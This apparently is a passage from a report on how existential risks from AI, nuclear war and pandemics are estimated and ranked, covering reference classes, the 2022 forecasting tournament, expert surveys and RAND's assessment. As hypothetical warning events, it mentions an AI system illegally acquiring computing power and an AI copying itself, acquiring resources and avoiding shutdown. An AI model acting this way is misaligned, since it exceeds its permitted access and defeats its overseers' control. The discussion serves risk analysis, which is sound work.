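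The analyst settled on a still lower figure, about 6 in a trillion a year, after averaging the result with an estimate based on the death tolls of past wars. That second estimate, which combined 111 statistical models, was about 6 in 100 trillion. Another researcher had fitted a single power law to the deaths in past wars and found an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, more than a billion times higher than the 111-model estimate. People can agree on the reference class and still get very different answers if none of its members comes close to the outcome in question.

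Accepting a very low figure also requires great confidence in the method. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has missed something and the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, and a 90 per cent chance that the risk is zero. Their overall estimate is then 1 in a million a year, about 1,800 times the product of the three numbers. That is still only 1 in 10,000 a century, which is too low to support Ord's figure.

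### Reference classes for AI

For AI, even the first step has no historical record, because nobody has yet built the system that people fear. Freitas-Groff collected reference classes that might substitute for that record, to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area, would cause human extinction. The table gives his results for the first 50 years after such a system arrives.

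| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out by a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

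Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, partly because many arguments about AI already compare humanity's position to that of gorillas. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived, as did 67 per cent of megafauna genera, the wider groups that contain species. If humans are the only relevant case, the chance of extinction is at least 50 per cent. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows they have never caused an extinction. Dividing the 50 per cent by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25 per cent, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1 per cent.

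Forecasters face a similar choice about which animals to use as the reference class. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 per cent of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia, where they had lived much longer. Forecasters who expect AI to overtake people abruptly will find the American and Australian animals the better comparison, while those who expect a gradual change will prefer the African and Eurasian ones. They therefore have to answer a large part of the question about AI before choosing the class.

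These extinctions took tens of thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff also had to adjust the figures to a 50-year period. He considered two assumptions about how fast an AI acts. If it acts at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in 50 years, and the human-based figures become zero. If its pace depends on how much computing it does, it could cause as many extinctions in that time as humans have in their whole history, and the figures stay the same.

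For past inventions, Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior again. Since no invention has caused human extinction, the estimate depends only on the number of inventions, *N*, and equals 1/(2 + 2*N*). It is 5 per cent if the threatening inventions are sorted into about nine distinct categories, and 0.6 per cent if they are counted one by one, which gives about 81. The same prior also gives a 0.6 per cent chance of a nuclear attack next year, because that estimate is also based on 81 trials in which nothing happened. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimates for inventions as an upper bound, since they leave out all other knowledge about extinction.

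He trusts the other two classes, products and AI systems so far, much less. For products, the top of the range is the share of car models that manufacturers recalled within 50 years, and the bottom is the chance of dying from contaminated meat. For AI systems so far, he fitted curves to the deaths in a database of AI incidents and extended them to eight billion deaths, but none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit.

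The estimate also depends on how the classes are combined. If one class gives 10 per cent and another 0.001 per cent, their ordinary average is about 5 per cent, while their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 0.1 per cent. Freitas-Groff's 50-year figures come to about 4 per cent by the first method and 0.03 per cent by the second. His summary puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He doesn't show how he arrived at that range, but the choice of class, which cases it includes and the method of averaging can each change the estimate by a factor of roughly a hundred.

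Superhuman AI would be both an invention and a newly intelligent competitor. Inventions have never wiped out humanity, newly intelligent competitors have wiped out many species, and no past case was both. This is close to the case in which Reichenbach thought that nobody could draw an inference.

Freitas-Groff accepts that the two sides of a dispute can keep answering each other with new reference classes, but he still thinks the exercise is informative because it shows what someone has to believe to reach a given number. To get an extinction probability well above 50 per cent from his classes, a forecaster has to rely almost entirely on what humans did to the megafauna. His figures for control surprised him more. Classes such as the share of resources that governments and companies hold suggest that AGI might come to control between 5 and 60 per cent of what humans control now. If so, AI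 should rank higher on a list of existential risks than on a list of extinction risks.

### The case against any number for AI

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think reference classes are no use for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory or asking for trust in personal judgement, and that none of these works for this risk.

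Estimating a probability from past cases works only as well as those cases resemble the new one. Car insurers do well because next year's accidents resemble last year's, and their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on the data set. Political events are harder, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has defended using reference classes even for a Greek exit from the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI is much harder still, because the main uncertainties are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and past extinctions of megafauna are no guide to either. They concede that the difference is one of degree, so their claim that AI has no reference class is a judgement that the past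 cases are too dissimilar. The hundredfold differences between estimates that Freitas-Groff reports are good evidence for that judgement.

Deduction works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls with size. They can safely extend that curve to large impacts because the same physics governs both. Nobody has that assurance for pandemics or wars. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it to the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

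That leaves personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that well-informed forecasters give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 or more. A good track record doesn't help much, because it comes mostly from ordinary events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

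These numbers are less damning than they look, because they depend on mixing rare events with common ones. Someone could test the two forecasters on rare events alone. If a forecaster gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, those forecasts are probably too high, since there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of that if they were right. Distinguishing a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take tens of thousands of events, which is hard but not hopeless. The more serious obstacle is that skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

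Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't meet this standard. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would raise it.

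### The case for writing a number down anyway

A product manager at Metaculus answered that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. "Negligible" is a claim about the odds, and readers will take it to mean different things. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers to put percentages on such phrases, their answers varied widely.

The reply also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February. Metaculus users gave it a 34 per cent chance in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent by 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after a news outlet ran an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This example reflects well on forecasting, but it doesn't meet the objection. Forecasting the invasion had three advantages that forecasting extinction by 2100 lacks: states have often invaded their neighbours, satellites could photograph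 the troops, and everyone learned the outcome within weeks.

A hypothetical example in the same reply is more persuasive, partly because it contains a mistake. A person puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in a million and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of arriving at 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the person's original estimate. Simple arithmetic reveals the error, which nobody could have found if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

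Probabilities can therefore be useful for checking a person's reasoning even if they are poor measurements of the world. This is a reason to ask forecasters for probabilities and compare how they change, but it does not justify a ministry treating a 10 per cent chance of extinction by AI like a 10 per cent chance of a flood.

### When evidence can't settle the disagreement

Forecasters whose initial estimates differ widely usually converge as evidence comes in. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that this may not happen for AI. Its author calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits lead everyone to the same narrow range.

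The argument relies on Bayes' rule, under which a person's new odds on one theory over another equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first theory than the second. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe each year and an optimistic one gives 0.1 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely and then sees ten years without a catastrophe should still give the pessimistic theory a probability of about 48 per cent, because ten such years were likely under both theories.

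More dramatic evidence may not help either, because people can read it in opposite ways. The essay cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI will probably kill everyone and compared it to an incoming asteroid. If a new model found many security flaws, the news could move people further apart. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's framework might conclude that AI was outrunning human control, while someone who shared Bostrom's might see a warning that would prompt governments to act in time.

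The author also claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change the starting beliefs. This is true only of theories that predict no trouble until AI passes some threshold, because safe years before the threshold are not evidence against them. In the example above, a thousand safe years would favour the optimistic theory by more than 8,000 to 1. A theory that gave a 20 per cent chance of trouble each year would lose most of its support within ten safe years. Many people who worry about AI do hold a threshold theory, so the problem is real, but it is narrower than the author suggests.

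Nobody can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" in any finite time, because humanity might still recover later. People who try to make the phrase precise will define it differently and so estimate the probabilities of different events. Extinction mostly avoids this problem because somebody could, in principle, check whether any humans were still alive.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* also proposes a remedy in which the rival camps agree beforehand on events that would have to precede a catastrophe, and on which way each event should move their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own initiative. Such events might happen often enough to have a base rate, and forecasters could then build a relevant track record. Agreeing on which way each event should move the estimates is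 the hard part, because the camps would have to settle what the event means before anyone knows whether it will happen.

### When a reference class is good enough

A reference class is good enough to use if its past cases came about in much the same way as the feared event would, and if the other classes a reasonable person might choose lead to the same decision.

Nuclear attack passes this test for most purposes, because the estimates for the century range only from 33 to 80 per cent. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population also passes if the question is only whether to prepare for one. Extinction by nuclear war fails, because experts who start from the same facts about bombs and soot give estimates that differ by a factor of thousands. Estimates for the older hazards therefore have no great advantage over those for AI when the outcome is human extinction.

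For AI, how much the choice of reference class matters depends on how the estimate will be used. At the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. That is enough to justify a good deal of safety research, and the top of the range strengthens the case. Halting AI development would require giving up far more, and might seem wise at 1 in 6 but reckless at 1 in 10,000. For that decision, choosing the reference class effectively means choosing the policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full.

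Anyone who presents a single base rate for AI should therefore also give the figure from the next most plausible reference class. Readers would interpret a 50 per cent chance of extinction, based on the fate of the megafauna, very differently if they also saw the 6 per cent from counting the other great apes.

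## Collecting estimates from experts and forecasters

When there are too few past cases to estimate a risk from, anyone ranking hazards has to ask people how likely they think each one is. The answers are subjective probabilities, like Ord's, but many people can give estimates using the same definitions. The ranking can change depending on who is asked, how the questions are worded, whether respondents debate them and how their answers are combined.

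The largest attempt to collect estimates from experts and forecasters on AI, pandemics and nuclear war together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run it, described its origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Many people were citing the table in *The Precipice*, which held only one person's forecasts, and Karger and Philip Tetlock wanted to know whether other experts would give similar numbers.

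### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that this works badly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A prize for correctly predicting survival to 2100 could not be paid for 78 years, and one for correctly predicting extinction could never be collected. The institute therefore promised accuracy prizes only for questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more the closer they came. Someone who expects the others to reason carefully should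 do well by reasoning carefully too, but the method would reward a shared mistake just as much. The institute also offered prizes for well-argued written explanations.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. They discussed them in groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise them.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
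4. Each merged group saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could make a last revision.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Karger said the organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

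Forecasts about the worst pandemics got less scrutiny than those about AI and nuclear war. The institute's funders feared that debating how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might inspire someone to attempt it, so participants answered those questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion. Seven specialists in biological risk completed the second survey.

### Which hazard came first

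The table gives the final median estimates for 2100. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, published the AI figures. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the figures for nuclear war, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives those for pathogens. The experts in each row are specialists in that hazard.

| Hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
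|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The order of AI and nuclear war depends on the group and the outcome. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts thought AI the most likely cause of both. They also ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war for extinction, while superforecasters put the extinction risk from engineered pathogens at less than a seventh of the risk from nuclear war. The four columns contain three different rankings, and only the experts' ranking for extinction matches Ord's.

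The superforecasters' reversal makes sense if an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives a chance of about 1 in 6 for AI and 1 in 54 for nuclear war. Several teams argued that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare people on remote islands or in the Arctic. Those who feared AI argued that it might need to succeed only once.

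The ranking also depends on the forecast date. For 2030, superforecasters gave nuclear war 50 times AI's chance of causing a catastrophe and ten times AI's chance of causing extinction. The specialists also thought nuclear war more likely to cause a catastrophe by then, at 1 per cent against 0.35 per cent for AI, but gave each a 0.02 per cent chance of causing extinction. For 2050, both groups gave AI the higher chance of causing extinction. A funder whose plans ended in 2030 could have used this tournament to justify putting nuclear war first.

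Estimates could differ widely from past frequencies even where a long record existed. Several teams calculated from the history of epidemics that there was a 20 to 24 per cent chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The final medians were far lower, at 3.6 per cent among superforecasters and 8.1 per cent among biology specialists. Forecasters most often cited better medicine as the reason.

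When asked how they would spend an extra $10,000, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe. After the tournament, superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these hazards, and they gave the most to nuclear war. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded at the time.

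### Experts who chose their field because they feared it

The same superforecasters estimated every hazard, but the experts' estimates come from different groups, with about 30 AI specialists supplying the first row, 13 nuclear specialists the second and seven biology specialists the next two. If people who go into AI safety are more pessimistic than people who go into arms control, AI will rank first even if the hazards are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives some reason to worry about this, since participants who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others too.

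The institute also asked 45 experts from other fields about nuclear war, and their median estimate for a catastrophe was 8 per cent, the same as the nuclear specialists'. This group presumably included most of the AI specialists. If so, the higher estimate for an AI catastrophe than for a nuclear one probably reflects more than temperament. For extinction by nuclear war, the median among experts from other fields was 0.19 per cent, about a third of the nuclear specialists' figure.

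About 42 per cent of the experts had also been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and AI risk is one of its priorities. The biology experts included eight graduate students, and Williams warns against treating the biology group as representative of its field, because the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. A reader of the announcement added that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

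Choosing AI researchers with no interest in safety would create the opposite problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. The tournament is some evidence against the first explanation, because superforecasters spent months reading the experts' arguments and hardly changed their estimates.

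Superforecasters aren't a neutral jury either. They earned the title on questions that resolved within about two years, mostly in politics and economics.

### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can greatly change people's estimates of tiny probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, the institute found that people who gave the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. A shift of that size would turn 1 per cent into 1 in 100 million. Few people have an intuition for such small numbers, and someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may write 1 per cent in one format and 1 in a million in the other.

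A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, since most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader answered that even an effect a thousand times weaker could still cause a large error. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", because most research on forecasting uses events with a true probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

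The format probably inflates estimates for rare events more than for common ones, so it can distort the ranking as well as the probabilities. Suppose that nobody writes down less than 0.1 per cent because smaller percentages feel silly. A hazard with a true risk of 1 in a million would then look equal to one with a true risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone ranking hazards can check for this by asking half the respondents for odds and half for percentages, then comparing the two rankings. Combining estimates from different sources is riskier, since Ord's table uses odds and the tournament used percentages.

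### Averages that hide disagreement

The forecasts behind the medians in the table vary enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools the tournament's experts and superforecasters and expresses their forecasts as annual risks. Compounded over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the fifth percentile for extinction by AI comes to about 1 in a million and the ninety-fifth to 37 per cent. The table shows three kinds of average, compounded in the same way.

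| Average | Extinction by AI | Extinction by nuclear war | AI relative to nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0% | 0.10% | about 10 times |
| Mean | 8.9% | 1.6% | about 6 times |
| Geometric mean | 0.43% | 0.07% | about 6 times |

The choice of average changes the AI figure by a factor of about 20, but AI ranks above nuclear war for this outcome whichever average is used.

Each kind of average has a weakness. A few people who are nearly certain of doom can pull up the mean. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the calculation leaves out the seven participants who gave exactly zero for AI. The median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. Medians also don't add up. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war and pathogens total less than half of 1 per cent, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent, so dividing one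 median by another gives the wrong figure for a hazard's share of the total.

Another approach is to give more weight to the people who best predicted other people's answers. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole. The lower figure comes from only five people, which weakens the case for trusting it. Superforecasters also scored better because they predicted one another well, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members have often talked about forecasts.

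### What argument changed

The organisers hoped that argument would bring the two sides together, but in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months, despite the rewards for persuasion. They think people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to check the answer in their lifetimes. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

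The format may be partly to blame. One participant remembered his team as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another thought the subject was too complicated for comment threads and would have preferred calls.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, more time and video calls. It brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The institute reports in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

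At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10 per cent, and the concerned group's was 25 per cent. At the end, the medians were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Even that small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

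The two sides also looked for questions that would be resolved before 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1 per cent, but said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The question would therefore probably do little to close the gap, but a positive finding would be a strong warning.

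Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. Their median estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome in the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, the death of half of humanity and widespread misery. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

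The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain hard, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points, in effect different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from the large animals that died out when humans arrived.

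The gap between 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent matters a great deal for ranking AI against other hazards, since the lower figure is close to most estimates for nuclear war and the higher one is far above them. It matters less for deciding whether AI is a serious hazard. Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying should get the same policy response.

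### Checking the forecasts that have come due

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
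| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here but worse on some questions about green technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts seem to have expected fast technical change in general, which was right for AI but wrong for green technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

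This evidence gives little reason to defer to either group. Individual participants forecast much more accurately than educated members of the public, but no more accurately than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to ask many people.

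The institute hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose extinction estimates to trust, but the most and least accurate participants held similar views about the risks by 2100. It found no correlation between accuracy and those views, though with only 38 questions it could have missed a weak one.

The errors about AI have a limited bearing on the extinction forecasts, because people who underestimated the speed of progress probably also put the arrival of dangerous systems too late. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The higher figures are the relevant ones for someone who now thinks such AI is almost certain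 by 2070. They would also put AI further ahead of nuclear war as an extinction risk, unless the same AI made nuclear war more likely. But the experts' median is still six times the superforecasters' when both groups make the same assumption about timing, so the missed benchmarks can't account for most of their disagreement.

### Surveys that cover only AI

AI researchers outside the tournament have given similar answers. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, which surveyed thousands of researchers who had published AI papers, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction was about 5 per cent (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism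 and reports the complaint that speculation about the future distracts from the harm AI already does through discrimination and loss of privacy. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't show that the respondents misreported their beliefs.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the latest large study, from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, three in this case, and see one another's reasons between rounds. This lets experts consider each other's arguments while making it harder for well-known participants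 to influence the rest by reputation.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 per cent and the concentration of power at 18.0 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even assuming people took practical precautions.

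These percentages look far more alarming than the tournament's mainly because they include much less severe harm. An event counted if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as democracy. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Lowering the threshold raises the figures for other hazards too. Superforecasters gave a 4 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, eight times their figure for a nuclear catastrophe by then.

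The 24 figures can't be added together either, because an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon could count under both of the top risks. Those two risks are effectively tied, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.

The study can help a government decide which AI risks to prioritize. Neither it nor the AI Impacts survey can be used to rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, because the researchers didn't ask about them. Adding a nuclear estimate from another source would mean comparing estimates that come from different people and use different thresholds and periods.

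The same goes for the figures people at AI companies give in public, which are individual remarks and not survey results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the odds of "annihilation" at 20 per cent, as Anderson reports. These are different events, and neither is the one Hubinger estimated, extinction within a decade. Amodei's could include outcomes in which nobody dies. People who volunteer a number may also be more worried than colleagues who stay silent. Among prominent researchers, stated estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

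### How forecasts from 2022 reached a ranking in 2026

Participants in the tournament made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December, *The Lancet* announced its Commission on global threats. The institute published the tournament's results in July 2023 in a report of more than 750 pages, and other writers soon began using material from it.

In 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treated the pandemic forecasts as the "gold standard", but warned that they weren't necessarily correct and that there were only 14 biosecurity experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) used the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent as the extinction risk in a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes". In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues wrote that the tournament's forecasters had put the risk of extinction by AI at roughly 3 per cent. That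 was the AI specialists' estimate, about eight times the superforecasters'. Even Karger misremembered the numbers when he spoke to Rodriguez and Harris, giving the estimates for all causes combined, 6 and 1 per cent, as the estimates for AI.

The Lancet Commission's ranking followed in October 2026. It used extinction figures from the tournament because there was no historical record to model. Anderson mentions 80 subject experts, but the Commission's 3 per cent figure for AI came from only 29 of them, the AI specialists.

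The Commission described superforecasters as people who "consistently make unusually accurate predictions about future events". By then the institute had found that these superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on the questions that had resolved, and that they had given AI's Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance. The Commission's choice to use their forecasts is still understandable, because hardly anyone else had asked a large group about AI and nuclear war under the same definitions. But the 3 per cent in the Commission's ranking is the same estimate as the 3 per cent in the Delphi study.

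*The Economics of p(doom)* reports a more recent forecast, from March 2026, in which Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Unlike the tournament's participants, Metaculus users can revise their forecasts whenever the news changes.

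## Placing the hazards side by side when the evidence is unequal

A table of hazards can contain three kinds of number. Geologists count past volcanic eruptions and divide by the years in the record. Climate scientists run models of future warming. The 3 per cent chance of extinction by AI, from the 2022 forecasting tournament, is the median belief of 29 AI specialists. All three look like probabilities, so a reader can rank them quickly, but the meaning of that ranking is less clear.

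Probabilities can be compared even when the evidence behind them is unequal. Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, while nobody has tossed a second coin, which could have any bias. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50 per cent for both, and a gambler should accept the same odds on either. But if each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the chance stays at about 50 per cent for the tested coin and rises to 80 per cent for the untested one, by the rule of succession.

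A frequency measured over a long record rests on more evidence than a belief about AI. Someone who has to decide today can still compare the two numbers, but anyone drawing up a ranking meant to last ten years should expect the AI figure to change much more. A single column of probabilities doesn't show this difference.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

Congress asked for a ranking of that kind in December 2022. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, now part of the U.S. Code (2022), requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year and every ten years after that. The report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. For each specific threat, the law requires those separate estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

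According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the department commissioned the work from RAND and published it in late October 2024, ten months after the deadline. The report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. The table condenses the material on the first three from the report's summary.

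| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions about safety and use, among much else | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects; weaker on indirect effects, though better than for many other catastrophes |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour raises it; science may make pandemics less severe | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |

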